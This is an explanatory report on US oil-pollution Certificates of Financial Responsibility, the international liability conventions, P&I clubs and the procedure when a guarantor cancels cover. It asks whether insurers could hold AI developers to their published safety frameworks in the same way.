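# Oil pollution certificates of financial responsibility and insurer cancellation as a regulatory trigger

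## Why ships must prove they can pay for a spill

The US Coast Guard issues a Certificate of Financial Responsibility (COFR) to a ship's operator who has shown that money will be available to pay for an oil spill, up to a legal maximum. With a few exceptions, every vessel of more than 300 gross tons needs one to operate in US waters, according to the Coast Guard's *About Vessel Certification*. Most other maritime countries run a similar scheme under a treaty, the 1992 Civil Liability Convention. It had 145 member states in March 2025, according to the *Explanatory Note* (2025) of the IOPC Funds, the intergovernmental bodies that compensate victims of tanker spills. A tanker carrying more than 2,000 tonnes of persistent oil, such as crude or heavy fuel oil, may not use a member's port without a certificate showing that it is insured.

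An insurer or other firm, called the guarantor, usually backs the certificate by promising to pay if the shipowner does not. If the guarantor gives notice that it is withdrawing and nobody takes its place, the ship loses its right to operate where the certificate is required. A private firm can thus stop a dangerous activity by withdrawing, without a regulator having to prove that the owner did anything wrong.

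The same link might work for AI developers. The companies that develop the most capable AI models have published promises about how they will limit severe risks, but outsiders have few ways to hold them to those promises. An insurer would have one if ending a developer's cover also ended its permission to operate. No AI law appears to contain such a rule, so most of the evidence has to come from ships.

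### The judgment-proof problem

Suppose a company owns only one tanker and is worth $20 million. A bad spill would do $200 million of damage and has a 2 percent chance of happening each year, so the expected damage is $4 million a year. Better maintenance and crew training would cost $1 million a year and halve that chance, saving $2 million a year in expected damage. A company that had to pay for all the damage would spend the money. But this company can lose no more than its $20 million, so the measures would reduce its own expected loss by only $200,000 a year, and it will not spend $1 million on them.

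Lawyers call such a company judgment-proof because a court can order it to pay $200 million, but the victims will collect at most a tenth of that. *The Judgment Proof Problem*, by the economist Shavell (1986), models how much such a firm spends on preventing accidents. Let x be what the firm spends on care, p(x) the probability of an accident, which falls as x rises, and L the harm an accident does. Society does best if the firm picks the x that minimises x + p(x)L. A risk-neutral firm whose assets A are smaller than L minimises x + p(x)A instead. It therefore spends too little on care, and nothing if A is small enough.

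Having few assets also distorts an owner's decision about whether to sail at all. Suppose the tanker earns $2.5 million a year before accident costs. Even with the better maintenance, it costs society $3 million a year ($2 million of expected damage and $1 million of upkeep), so it ought to stay in port. The owner sends it out because he counts only $400,000 of expected loss.

An owner may not buy liability insurance unless required to. A fair premium for $200 million of cover is $4 million a year, and nine-tenths of that would pay for damage that the owner could otherwise leave to the victims. In Shavell's model, a firm that is indifferent to risk never buys such cover, and a cautious one buys it only if its assets are above a certain level.

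Under compulsory insurance, the owner must pay $4 million to insure a badly kept ship or $2 million to insure a well kept one, so spending $1 million on maintenance saves $2 million in premiums. A ship that earns $2.5 million stops sailing, while one that earns $5 million keeps sailing and is better maintained. This depends on the insurer being able to tell how well the owner keeps the ship. If it can't, it has to charge the same premium either way, and a fully insured owner has no reason to take care. That can be worse than no insurance, because an uninsured owner with $20 million at stake would spend $100,000 on a measure that halved the risk, and a fully insured owner would not.

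The law could instead require every shipowner to have $200 million of its own. Shavell objects that this would exclude firms that could afford the *expected* damage, and would be worth having in the business, merely because they could not pay for the worst case from their own assets. Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, returns to both remedies and repeats the warning about what insurers can observe, which matters a good deal for AI.

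### Two spills and two bodies of law

On 18 March 1967 the tanker *Torrey Canyon*, bound for Wales with 120,000 tons of crude oil, ran onto a reef between Land's End and the Scilly Isles. *Ships that Changed the Law* (Rares, 2017) describes how hard it was for Britain and France to get anyone to pay. The owner was a Bermudian company, the flag was Liberian, and the ship had sunk, which left nothing for a court to seize. The governments had to prove fault, and even then the owner could limit its liability in England to about £1.75 million, roughly a quarter of what they wanted. To bring the owner to court, they had to catch one of its other ships. A British government lawyer caught the *Lake Palourde* in Singapore, but the French, who chased her in a launch as she left, had to turn back at the three-mile limit. The claims settled for £3 million in November 1969. A diplomatic conference in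 Brussels was then working on the first Civil Liability Convention, which made the tanker's owner liable without proof of fault, required the owner to insure, and let victims claim directly from the insurer. Tanker owners had meanwhile set up a voluntary compensation scheme, according to ITOPF's *Our History*, but the convention made insurance a condition of trading.

The American law has a different origin. On 24 March 1989 the *Exxon Valdez* grounded in Prince William Sound, Alaska. Within six hours it had spilled about 10.9 million gallons of crude, which eventually reached more than 1,100 miles of coastline, according to NOAA's *The Oil Pollution Act of 1990* (2020). Exxon had the money to pay. Clean-up cost more than $2 billion, and the company agreed to pay $900 million in civil claims, according to E&E News' *30 years later, Exxon Valdez's legacy still gushes*. But the spill exposed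 two other deficiencies, named in the U.S. Coast Guard's *Oil Pollution Act of 1990 (OPA)*: the federal government had too little money of its own to respond, and federal law compensated only a narrow range of losses. The Act, which President George H. W. Bush signed on 18 August 1990, addressed both, raised the limits of liability and widened the duty to show financial responsibility. NOAA dates the introduction of the original House bill to eight days before the grounding, although people usually credit the spill with the Act's passage. The United States has stayed outside the international compensation fund and attends its meetings as an observer, according to the IOPC Funds' *2025 Annual Report* (2026).

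### Strict liability, with a ceiling

Both bodies of law make the polluter strictly liable, meaning that the victim need not prove that anyone was careless. Before 1969, having to prove this was a real obstacle. Rares describes an English case from the 1950s in which a master pumped 400 tons of oil into an estuary to save his stranded ship and crew. The oil fouled the foreshore at Southport, but the House of Lords awarded the town nothing because it had not proved negligence. Under the convention, the owner escapes liability only in a few situations, which the IOPC Funds' *Liability and Compensation for Oil Pollution Damage* (2025) quotes from the treaty. They are mainly war, an exceptional and irresistible natural event, deliberate damage by a third party, and a public authority's neglect of lights or other navigational aids. For the last two, the owner must show that the third party's act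 or the authority's neglect was the whole cause of the damage.

Several national maritime law associations opposed the change, arguing that it would upset the structure of maritime law for the sake of a cargo far less dangerous than nuclear material. A less obvious difficulty follows from Shavell's model. Under a negligence rule, a firm that takes proper care owes nothing, so even a fairly poor firm has a strong reason to meet the standard. Under strict liability, care only makes a payout less likely, so a firm that could not pay in full anyway has less to gain from taking care. Strict liability is better for victims, but it makes the judgment-proof problem worse, which is a good reason to pair it with compulsory insurance.

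In exchange for strictness, the owner gets a ceiling. Under the 1992 convention the limit depends on the ship's gross tonnage, a measure of its internal volume. The treaty states amounts in Special Drawing Rights (SDR), the International Monetary Fund's unit of account, worth about $1.33 each in March 2025. A ship of up to 5,000 tons has a limit of SDR 4.51 million. Each further ton adds SDR 631, up to a maximum of SDR 89.77 million, or about $119 million. For a tanker of 50,000 gross tons this gives:

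4,510,000 + (45,000 × 631) = SDR 32.9 million, or about $44 million.

The original American limit for large tankers was the greater of $1,200 per gross ton and $10 million, according to Environment Hawai`i's *Congress Gets Tough On Spillers*. For the same ship, that would be $60 million. The American limit is also easier to overcome, because it doesn't apply if gross negligence, wilful misconduct or illegal activity caused the spill. Under the convention, a claimant must prove that the owner personally intended the damage, or was reckless and knew that it would probably result.

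In both systems, the ceiling also sets how much cover the owner has to show. If the company with $20 million has a ship with a $44 million limit, the owner and insurer together stand to lose $44 million from a $200 million spill. Halving a 2 percent risk is worth about $440,000 a year to them, still less than the $1 million it costs. Compulsory insurance therefore strengthens the incentive to prevent a spill, but leaves it well below the cost of doing so.

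Victims can receive more than this sum in the 123 member states of the 1992 Fund, where a second layer of compensation brings the total to SDR 203 million (about $270 million). A third, optional layer raises it to SDR 750 million. But companies that receive oil by sea finance these layers through a levy per tonne received, whatever the condition of the ships that brought it, so the extra compensation does little to make a particular owner careful.

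### P&I clubs

The most important insurers here are protection and indemnity (P&I) clubs, which are not-for-profit mutual insurers owned by the shipowners they cover. They pay for owners' liabilities to other people, including for pollution, injury and death. The first dates from 1855. Ordinary policies then covered only three-quarters of an owner's liability for collision damage, and new legislation on fatal accidents had increased what owners might owe, according to Gard's *Protection and Indemnity (P&I) cover*. The twelve clubs in the International Group of P&I Clubs now cover about 90 percent of the world's ocean-going tonnage, according to the group's *Enclosed Space Entry*.

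The twelve clubs compete for members but share their large claims. According to West P&I's *Group Reinsurance Rates 2026/27*, each club bears the first $10 million of a claim alone in 2026/27, all the clubs together bear the next $90 million, and reinsurance comes in above $100 million. A careless owner can therefore cost the other members of its club money, and a claim above $10 million costs the members of the other eleven clubs money too. That gives all of them a reason to care how an owner runs its ships, but whether they act on it is an empirical question. Because the International Group has a near-monopoly, an owner it rejects has few reputable insurers to turn to, though there are disreputable ones.

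### What AI developers promise

A safety framework is an AI developer's published policy on how it will assess and limit severe risks from its models, such as Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy or OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. The developer writes the framework and can revise it, even where a state law requires publication, and the temptation to revise is presumably strongest when keeping to it has become expensive. An insurer could counter that temptation with an adherence condition, a term that makes keeping to the framework a requirement of the developer's insurance policy. The general idea is old. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout 2025) lists cover that depends on the customer's risk management among insurers' standard tools for reducing losses. Trout works for an AI insurer and favours a mandate for frontier developers, but also presents the critics' evidence, including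 cases where insurers underpriced risk to win market share or encouraged customers to comply superficially or hide information. Shavell's warning applies here too, because a surveyor can inspect a hull, but it is much less clear that an underwriter can tell whether a developer tested a model as thoroughly as its framework requires.

### Permission, promise and conditions

Anyone who wants to copy the shipping arrangement has to keep its parts separate, because each has a different legal basis and can fail on its own.

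One part is a public permission to operate. The statute behind the COFR, reproduced in OpenJurist's *33 USC 2716*, requires a ship to have evidence of financial responsibility, meaning proof acceptable to the authorities that money will be available up to a stated amount. If a ship lacks this evidence, even if there has been no spill, the government must withhold the clearance it needs to leave port and may also refuse it entry, detain it or, as a last resort, seize and keep it.

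The guarantor separately promises to pay spill victims, who may claim from it directly, up to the amount it has guaranteed, even if they have had no prior dealings with it. The guarantor can use the defences that the Act gives the shipowner, and can argue that the owner's wilful misconduct caused the spill. It cannot use any other defence based on its dealings with the owner unless the regulations specifically allow it.

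The insurer also sets private conditions, which the owner accepts in return for cover, in a contract that the victims never signed. An adherence condition would be one of these. A guarantor cannot turn away victims because the owner broke such a condition, so insurers enforce it mostly through the price of cover and the threat to end it. Ending cover can also remove the ship's permission to operate. Once a US guarantor's thirty days' notice has run out and no replacement has come forward, the ship is in the same position as one that never had a certificate. The Coast Guard need not ask whether the owner broke a condition, so the result is the same whether the guarantor found the ship dangerous or simply wants to leave the business.

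## How a US certificate is obtained and how much it must cover

The US rules are in Part 138 of Title 33 of the Code of Federal Regulations. The Federal Register's *Financial Responsibility-Vessels; Superseded Pollution Funds* (2021) explains that the current text dates largely from December 2021, when the Coast Guard extended the scheme to more ships and wrote several of its working practices into law. Besides the vessels over 300 gross tons mentioned earlier, the U.S. Coast Guard's *33 CFR Part 138* requires a certificate for any tank vessel over 100 gross tons that uses US waters or ports. A vessel of any size also needs one if it transfers US-bound oil at sea within the US exclusive economic zone, which reaches 200 nautical miles from the coast.

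Congress ordered the lower threshold for tank vessels in 2010, and the regulation followed eleven years later. It extended the certificate requirement to about 465 small tankers. The exemptions cover barges without engines that carry neither oil nor hazardous substances, and government ships unless they are trading.

Each ship has one applicant, called the COFR Operator in the regulation. A ship may have an owner, a separate operator and a demise charterer, which hires the bare ship and runs it as if it were the owner. Each is liable for the whole cost of a spill up to the limit, but one sum of money meets the financial requirement for all of them. They choose one operator to deal with the Coast Guard. A company that hires the ship for a voyage or a period without taking over its operation cannot be the applicant.

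The certificate names the ship's operator, so it does not pass to a buyer. Someone who buys a ship in an American port needs a new certificate at once, but the Coast Guard can enforce this only if it knows about the sale. Operators had often failed to report sales, and doubt about who would pay had slowed the response to some spills. The 2021 rule therefore requires an operator to report a planned transfer at least 21 business days before the new certificate is needed, and to say where the ship will be on the day of the transfer.

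### Applying

The operator files an application, evidence of financial responsibility and the name of an agent in the United States who can accept legal papers. These must reach the Coast Guard's National Pollution Funds Center at least 21 days before the ship needs its certificate. The fees are $200 for the application and $100 for each ship. A certificate lasts up to three years, and the operator must request renewal between 90 and 21 days before it expires.

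Twenty-one days is a long time for a ship that picks up a cargo at short notice. The Center used to expedite applications from ships that were already within the 96-hour notice they must give before arriving. It ended the practice on 30 March 2026, in a notice reproduced in *Changes to the Processing of Urgent Applications* (2026) from SIGCo, a Bermuda firm that issues guaranties. The Center had been handling several urgent applications a day and concluded that this penalised the hundreds of operators who filed on time. It will now consider an exception only if an officer of the operating company explains in detail why the application is late. If it grants one, it passes the explanation to the officials who decide on civil penalties. By contrast, in 2021 the Coast Guard dropped a proposed requirement to request exceptions in writing and in advance, because a commenter persuaded it that this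 was too restrictive.

SIGCo advises shipowners to keep a guaranty in force for each ship even when no visit to the United States is planned. It charges $500 a year for this and deducts the fee from the premium if the ship does call there. The number of certificates in force may therefore be much higher than the number of ships trading with the United States at any one time.

The Coast Guard issues certificates only electronically and publishes them on its website. Since 2008 ships have not had to carry a copy. The regulation still sends applicants to the eCOFR website, but the U.S. Coast Guard's *Certificate of Financial Responsibility (COFR)* announces that site's closure and a future replacement. For now, applicants upload their forms to pay.gov, the federal payments site, and the Coast Guard posts its lists of active certificates as spreadsheets, according to the U.S. Coast Guard's *ECOFR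 Active Vessel Status*. The lists depend on staff to update them, and a federal government shutdown delayed both applications and list updates, according to NNPC's *US federal government shutdown impact on COFR applications renewals*, a marine insurer's notice to its members.

### The required amount

The sum has two parts because two statutes make the operator liable. The Oil Pollution Act deals with oil, and a 1980 law known as CERCLA deals with other hazardous substances. A self-propelled ship of more than 300 tons must show money for both, even if it never carries a hazardous cargo:

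required amount = oil amount + hazardous-substance amount

Each part is a rate multiplied by the ship's gross tonnage, or a fixed minimum if that is higher.

| Liability and type of ship | Rate per gross ton | Minimum |
|---|---|---|
| Oil: double-hull tanker over 3,000 tons | $2,500 | $21,521,000 |
| Oil: double-hull tanker of 3,000 tons or less | $2,500 | $5,380,300 |
| Oil: ships other than tankers | $1,300 | $1,076,000 |
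| Hazardous substances: ship over 300 tons carrying them as cargo | $300 | $5,000,000 |
| Hazardous substances: any other ship over 300 tons | $300 | $500,000 |

A double-hull tanker of 60,000 gross tons needs:

($2,500 × 60,000) + ($300 × 60,000) = $150 million + $18 million = $168 million.

A dry bulk carrier of 30,000 gross tons, which has oil on board only as fuel, needs:

($1,300 × 30,000) + ($300 × 30,000) = $39 million + $9 million = $48 million.

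The minimum coverage matters most for small ships. At $2,500 a ton, a 250-ton tanker would need only $625,000 in coverage, so the minimum of about $5.4 million applies. The tanker needs no coverage for hazardous substances because it is under 300 tons. Insurers told the Coast Guard they would charge between $300 and $1,000 a year to guarantee a tanker of this size.

The two parts are not interchangeable, so if the 60,000-ton tanker spills only oil, its guarantor owes at most $150 million and the victims cannot claim the other $18 million. The American figures are still high by international standards. The 50,000-ton tanker whose limit under the 1992 convention was about $44 million has an American oil limit of $125 million.

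The Coast Guard must adjust the oil limits for significant inflation at least every three years, but the CERCLA limits have no such adjustment, according to an earlier rule, *Financial Responsibility for Water Pollution (Vessels) and OPA 90 Limits of Liability*. The $300 rate therefore covers less clean-up every year. The Coast Guard's *Consumer Price Index Adjustments of Oil Pollution Act of 1990 Limits* (2022) set the current oil rates. It raised the double-hull rate from $2,300 to $2,500 a ton, effective 23 March 2023, according to the Standard Club, a P&I club. The regulation still had the same rates in September 2026, which suggests that the next adjustment is late. It also still lists a rate of $4,000 a ton for single-hull tankers, although these are no longer allowed to carry oil in US waters.

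### Ways to prove the money is there

Most operators use an insurance guaranty, an approved insurer's promise on an official form. A parent company or affiliate with enough money of its own can make a similar promise, called a financial guaranty in the regulation. An operator can also self-insure by showing that it could pay out of its own funds.

The regulation used to list a fourth method, the surety bond, in which a bonding company promises to pay if the operator does not. The Coast Guard removed it in 2021 because operators rarely if ever used it. When one commenter objected, the Coast Guard replied that operators could still use a bond under a general provision for other methods. To use that provision, an operator must apply at least 90 days ahead, explain why the ordinary methods will not work, and supply a draft of the guaranty. The Coast Guard will not accept a draft that merely alters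 a standard guaranty, and the regulation's example is a changed termination clause. An operator and an insurer therefore cannot simply agree on a different way for the insurer to withdraw.

### Self-insurance

A self-insurer must pass two tests, and the required amount is the threshold in both:

US net worth = assets in the United States − liabilities anywhere in the world

US working capital = current assets in the United States − current liabilities anywhere in the world

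Current assets are cash and whatever the firm expects to turn into cash within about a year, and current liabilities are debts due in that time. The tests count only a firm's American assets but all its debts, which makes them hard for foreign companies to pass. A Greek shipping group with $5 billion of property at home, $200 million in the United States and total debts of $300 million would have a net worth of minus $100 million for this purpose, and would have to find a guarantor.

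An operator with several ships needs to show only the highest amount required for any one of them. The owner of twenty 60,000-ton tankers needs the same $168 million as the owner of one, which is reasonable unless two of them have serious spills at about the same time. A parent company that guarantees several operators must add together the highest amount for each operator. If it has three subsidiaries, each with a tanker of this size, it needs both net worth and working capital of $504 million, plus the amount for its own ships if it also self-insures.

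Self-insurers send the Coast Guard audited accounts every year. A firm whose net worth is less than ten times the required amount must also send a sworn mid-year statement that it has stayed above the threshold. Any firm that falls below the threshold has five days to report it. The Coast Guard can waive the working-capital test for utilities, public bodies and charities where this serves a local public interest, and for any other firm that shows that working capital is not a significant factor in its finances. It then looks mainly at the firm's net worth and history of stable operations.

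An operator that qualifies as a self-insurer saves the premium but has to give the government its accounts. The U.S. Coast Guard's *Certificates of Financial Responsibility Under the Oil Pollution Act of 1990* points out that a firm unwilling to do so can buy insurance instead. A self-insurer also has no outside guarantor that can supervise how it runs its ships or put its certificate at risk by withdrawing.

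Shavell's model supports allowing self-insurance, because a firm that can pay for the damage it causes needs an insurer's supervision less than a poor firm does. This defence is weaker if the worst accident would cost far more than the required amount, because a firm can pass the test and still be unable to pay for a disaster. The regulation also doesn't require a self-insurer to set any money aside. The $168 million may be in assets that other creditors can claim, and it may shrink between reports. If a law for AI developers copied this option, the richest developers would presumably be the first to use it, and an insurer's safety conditions would not apply to them.

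### Approving the insurers

An insurer must apply to the Coast Guard to issue guaranties at least 90 days before an operator needs a certificate that relies on it. The insurer describes its structure, business practices, history and financial strength. It then reports any material changes within 90 days of the end of each financial year, so the Coast Guard can decide each year whether to keep accepting it. If the Coast Guard withdraws its approval, operators who relied on that insurer get a fixed period to find another.

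The regulation sets no minimum capital or credit rating. One commenter on the 2021 rule asked what evidence an insurer would have to produce, and to what level. The Coast Guard answered that the regulation was not specific and should not be, because the Center needed to keep its discretion. The same commenter complained that insurers could not tell which changes in their finances were material enough to report. The Coast Guard replied that a guarantor ought to know when something had impaired its ability to pay.

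Oddly, an operator must pass two numerical tests to insure its own ships, while an insurer that backs thousands of ships must satisfy officials who publish no threshold. This discretion lets the Coast Guard turn away a firm that has enough capital but a bad record of paying claims. It also means that an outsider cannot work out from the regulation how much money an insurer needs for the guaranties it has issued.

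Up to four insurers can share one guaranty to the US government, with each covering a set percentage of every claim. For the 60,000-ton tanker, four insurers might each take 25 percent of the $150 million for oil. If a spill cost $40 million, each would pay $10 million. The regulation forbids layering, in which one insurer would pay the first $50 million, say, and a second would pay only after that was used up. The P&I clubs share their own large claims this way. The ban spares claimants from having to establish which layer their claim falls into.

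When insurers share a guaranty, an insurer that has put a percentage on the form owes only that percentage. If one of four insurers with equal shares goes bankrupt, a quarter of the guaranty is lost. If the form gives no percentages, each insurer is liable for the whole amount. In either case, the insurers must appoint a lead insurer with authority to receive and settle claims for all of them.

### A test of ability to pay

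When the Coast Guard issued the 2021 rule, 26,163 vessels had certificates. There were also 8 Master Certificates, which cover ships held by builders, repairers, scrapyards and sellers, and 12 Fleet Certificates for barges. About 900 American and 9,000 foreign operators took part in the scheme. Four insurance companies accounted for more than 90 percent of the certificates, an average of almost 6,000 ships each, and self-insurers, parent companies and other insurers accounted for the rest. Self-insurance is therefore rare, probably because so few operators keep enough of their assets in the United States.

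The scheme costs the government little to run. Five examiners spend about 40 percent of their time on the paperwork, at a cost of roughly $253,000 a year. They can process many ships because they check little besides identity, tonnage and financial responsibility. Part 138 does not make a certificate depend on a ship's maintenance, crew training or spill history. The Coast Guard inspects ships under other laws.

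The certificate scheme appears to help make polluters pay. In a Coast Guard sample of 10,000 pollution incidents between 1990 and 2020, the agency recovered 88.64 percent of its costs when the vessel had a certificate and 17.45 percent when it did not, according to the Federal Register. The certificate probably does not account for the whole difference, because vessels without one include small craft that never needed it and abandoned hulks whose owners would have been hard to collect from under any rule. The comparison also does not show whether certified ships spill less.

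The guarantor is usually the one who asks about a ship's condition before it gets a certificate, if anyone does. Shoreline, for example, arranges guaranties only for ships that have P&I cover, including $500 million for pollution, and are registered with a full member of IACS. IACS is the association of the main societies that survey ships and certify their construction and upkeep.

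## What happens when a US guarantor gives notice

A guarantor that wants to stop covering a ship must send written notice to the ship's operator and the Coast Guard's National Pollution Funds Center, then keep covering the ship for another thirty days. After that, the operator must have a new guarantor or keep the ship out of US waters. In practice, the operator may have only about nine days to find a replacement, and the Coast Guard has some discretion over how to respond if the operator fails.

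### From notice to revocation

Suppose a guarantor withdraws from a 60,000-ton tanker, and both the Center and the operator receive its notice on Monday 1 March 2027. If nobody replaces the guarantor, the U.S. Coast Guard's regulation produces the following dates:

| Date in 2027 | What happens |
|---|---|
| 1 March | The Center and the operator receive the notice |
| 30 March | Last day on which the guaranty covers a new spill |
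| 31 March | The guaranty ends, and the Center's director may revoke the certificate |
| 1 April | If the director revoked it on 31 March with the ship in US waters, the operator must have reported this |
| 21 April | Last day to ask the director to reconsider |
| 21 May | A request made on 21 April fails if the director has not answered it |
| 29 June | Last day to ask for reinstatement without paying a new $200 application fee |

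The thirty days run from receipt of the notice, not from the date on the letter, as the Coast Guard explained in the Federal Register, so slow post gives the operator extra time. The forms differ slightly from the regulation on whose receipt counts. Under the U.S. Coast Guard's *Master Insurance Guaranty*, the form behind Master Certificates, the period starts when the Center receives the notice, provided the guarantor has also told the operator. Under the regulation, it starts once both have received it. If the notice reached the Center on 1 March and the operator on 5 March, the guaranty would end on 31 March under the form and on 4 April under the regulation. The regulation governs the form, so the later date is probably right.

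The U.S. Coast Guard's *Financial Guaranty* requires a parent company that guarantees its subsidiary's ships to give the same thirty days' notice. Any guarantor can withdraw from one ship and keep covering the rest of the operator's fleet. If several insurers share a guaranty, the lead insurer gives the notice.

When a guaranty ends, the certificate stays valid until the director revokes it, so for a time a ship can have a valid certificate and no guarantor. Previously, under the Code of Federal Regulations (2014), a certificate became invalid immediately and without warning if its holder failed to maintain evidence of financial responsibility. An outsider might not notice that a ship has lost its guarantor, because the details that the Coast Guard has to publish about a ship's certificate include the operator, the ship, its tonnage and the expiry date, but not the guarantor's name or a pending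 withdrawal.

The director must write to the operator before revoking a certificate for a reason the operator may not know about. An operator whose guarantor has just withdrawn already knows, so it is unclear whether the director must also warn it. If the director does, the operator can keep the certificate by showing before a stated date that it has cover again.

The guarantor can also rescind its notice. If the director has already revoked the certificate, the director may reinstate it, provided that the guarantor promptly reports that it has rescinded the notice and that there was no gap in cover. An insurer could therefore use a notice as a threat to make the owner repair the ship within thirty days. If the insurer rescinded the notice once the work was done, the owner would keep its certificate throughout.

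### Spills before the end date

Under the regulation, a guarantor that gives notice is still liable for any spill that begins before the end date. If the tanker spills oil on 30 March, the guarantor owes up to $150 million, even if the victims do not claim until months later. It would also have to pay for a leak that started on 29 March and continued into April. It owes nothing for a spill that begins on or after 31 March.

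Thirty days of unwanted cover is usually a small burden. Between 2016 and 2020, the Coast Guard recorded an average of 12 incidents a year involving ships that had certificates or would need them under its 2021 rule. That is about one a year for every 2,200 such ships. The Coast Guard expects guarantors to give about 4,000 notices a year, so the expected number of incidents during all those notice periods is roughly:

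4,000 × (30 ÷ 365) ÷ 2,200 ≈ 0.15 a year, or one every seven years.

A ship that an insurer has just judged dangerous is presumably riskier than average, but even at ten times the average risk, it would have only about a 1 in 2,700 chance of an incident in its last thirty days of cover. These figures are rough, and the risk is higher for ships that spend most of their time in US waters, because the average includes many ships with certificates that rarely go there.

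The guaranty can also outlast the certificate. If the director revokes a certificate because the operator lied on its application, for example, the guaranty stays in force until thirty days after the guarantor gives its own notice. This protects spill victims if the ship keeps sailing illegally. Because the guarantor remains liable during that time, it should give notice as soon as it hears of the revocation.

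### What is automatic and what is discretionary

Some consequences follow from the lack of cover, whatever the director does about the certificate, while others depend on an official deciding to act.

| Consequence | Does an official have a choice? |
|---|---|
| The ship may not use US waters or ports | No |
| The government withholds or revokes clearance to leave port | No |
| The director revokes the certificate | Yes |
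| The Coast Guard refuses the ship entry or detains it | Yes |
| The government seizes the ship and keeps it | Yes, although the law exposes every such ship to this |
| The government imposes a civil penalty | Yes |
| The Attorney General seeks an order to end operations | Yes |

The difference comes from the Oil Pollution Act, as reproduced by FindLaw, under which officials "shall" withhold clearance but "may" deny entry or detain a vessel. The ban on using US waters is in the regulation.

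Even if the director chooses not to revoke the certificate, the tanker cannot lawfully trade with the United States after 30 March, and officials must refuse to clear it. But they can refuse only if they know that the guaranty has ended. Revoking the certificate is presumably the most reliable way to tell them, so if the director is slow to revoke it, officials could clear a ship whose guaranty has ended.

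The maximum civil penalty under the Oil Pollution Act is now $59,114 a day, according to the eCFR's *Adjustment of Civil Monetary Penalties for Inflation*. The U.S. Coast Guard's summary for ship operators still lists an older figure of $44,539 a day. CERCLA has separate penalties of up to $71,545, or $214,637 for some repeat violations. Thirty days at the Oil Pollution Act's maximum would cost an operator about $1.8 million. Losing the ship would usually cost far more, so forfeiture is the heavier threat if the government is willing to use it. Anyone who makes a false statement to the Coast Guard to hide a gap in cover also risks criminal prosecution.

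### A ship caught in US waters

A ship that is outside US waters and the exclusive economic zone when it loses its certificate can stay away. If the certificate expires or the director revokes it while the ship is inside either area, the operator and the ship's other responsible parties are immediately in violation. The operator has 24 hours to notify the Center electronically. It must state where the ship is and what has changed, and arrange new evidence of financial responsibility. If nobody can reach the operator, or it no longer runs the ship, these duties fall on the other responsible parties, such as the owner.

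The 24 hours start when the certificate ends, not when the guaranty does. If the director took a week to revoke the tanker's certificate, the operator would have no duty to send this report until the revocation, even though it would have been using US waters illegally, without cover, since 31 March.

A ship without a valid guaranty may not use the port, but officials must also refuse it the clearance it needs to leave. The regulation has no special procedure for letting it go. Unless the owner obtains a new guaranty, officials decide what happens to the ship. An owner who doubts that it can replace its guarantor therefore has a strong reason to get the ship out before the thirty-day notice period ends. Owners have longer under the international conventions, which require three months' notice.

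### Nobody reviews the guarantor's reason

The notice must include the reason for ending the cover, if the guarantor knows it. It may not, for example, if a broker simply asked it to end the cover. The Coast Guard introduced this requirement in 2021. One commenter objected that it would turn guarantors into an enforcement mechanism and make them break confidentiality agreements with their customers. The Coast Guard replied that this was not its intention and kept the requirement. It dropped a broader proposal that guarantors also report any other change that would require a new certificate. Four commenters had objected to that proposal, mainly because a guarantor often cannot know of such a change until the operator reports it.

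The Coast Guard wants guarantors to give their reasons for cancelling, mainly so that it has background on the operator if there is a spill. It also expects the requirement to discourage guarantors from cancelling merely to shield themselves from liability. This is hard to follow, because guarantors normally cancel to avoid liability for future spills, and cancelling doesn't affect their liability for past ones. The Coast Guard estimated that adding the reason would take a guarantor five minutes, so it evidently expects a short explanation rather than a file of evidence.

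Nothing in the regulation lets the director reject a notice because the guarantor's reason for leaving is weak or mistaken. The ground for revoking the certificate is that the operator lacks acceptable evidence of financial responsibility, whatever that reason is.

The operator has 21 days after the revocation to ask the director to reconsider, in writing and with supporting documents. It might show that the guaranty never ended, or that a new one was already in place. The revocation stays in force in the meantime, and if the director does not answer within 30 days, the request fails automatically. That is the agency's final decision, after which the operator can normally go to court. Proving that the guarantor acted unfairly would still leave the ship without a guarantor, so an operator with that complaint has to rely on whatever rights its contract with the guarantor provides.

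This way, the Coast Guard does not have to investigate thousands of private disputes, and spill victims do not have to rely on a guarantor that has withdrawn. But a private firm can force a ship out of US trade for a bad reason, and no official will check the reason. The operator's main protection is that it can go to another guarantor.

### How long the owner really has

The regulation lists the end of a guaranty among the events that may require a new certificate, and an application for a new certificate is due 21 days in advance. If that deadline applies here, the tanker's operator has to submit a complete application by 10 March to be covered on 31 March. That leaves nine days of the 30-day notice period to find a new guarantor.

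Another deadline is even less realistic. Operators must report a planned sale 21 *business* days ahead. The same duty covers other changes that require a new certificate, and the Coast Guard's explanation of the 2021 rule expressly includes the end of a guaranty. For a certificate needed on 31 March, the report is due on 2 March, one day after the notice arrives. A public holiday during the month can push the deadline back to before the operator has received the notice. The Coast Guard probably wrote this rule with planned changes, such as sales, in mind.

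Other parts of the regulation suggest a more lenient approach. An operator whose guarantor loses the Coast Guard's approval keeps its certificate and pays no new fee if it finds another guarantor in the time allowed. An operator warned of revocation can also keep its certificate by fixing the problem in time. If the director treated a guarantor's withdrawal the same way, a new guaranty filed on 30 March would be enough. But the regulation does not clearly extend this treatment to an operator whose guarantor leaves by choice, so a careful operator should plan on nine days.

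The director can waive a deadline for good cause, but waivers have become harder to rely on since the Center stopped expediting urgent applications in March 2026. The Center's notice, reproduced by SIGCo, gives bad weather and other emergencies as examples of good cause. Losing a guarantor is a better excuse than accepting a late cargo, but the Center might reply that an operator with thirty days' warning should have applied in the first nine days. An operator that gets a waiver may still face a civil penalty.

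The operator also has few firms to choose from. The Coast Guard counted 14 insurance guarantors when it issued the 2021 rule. Under the terms in Shoreline's *COFR Solutions*, Maritime Insurance Solutions accepts a ship only after receiving three standard letters from the ship's P&I club, including an indemnity and an undertaking, though one club, Britannia, sends a single page. The operator's name in the letters should match its legal name on the application.

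These letters greatly affect how long a replacement takes. An operator in good standing with its club can probably get them quickly and move to another guarantor. If the club has dropped the ship, the operator must find a new club acceptable to the guarantor before applying for a guaranty, and the new club will presumably ask why the old one left. Nine days, or even thirty, may be too short for this. The deadline is therefore hardest to meet for ships that insurers have rejected as dangerous, which is useful if the aim is to keep them out, but it is just as hard for an owner that lost its club for an unfair reason.

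### How often this happens

The Coast Guard estimated from its past records that guarantors would give 4,000 notices a year, equivalent to about 15 percent of the ships that had certificates at the time. Most are probably routine. Some presumably follow a sale or a switch to a cheaper guarantor. The Coast Guard expected about 1,000 reports a year of new names and changes of ownership alone. It has collected guarantors' reasons for giving notice since the rule took effect in January 2022, so it should know how many notices followed a safety concern, but it does not appear to have published a breakdown.

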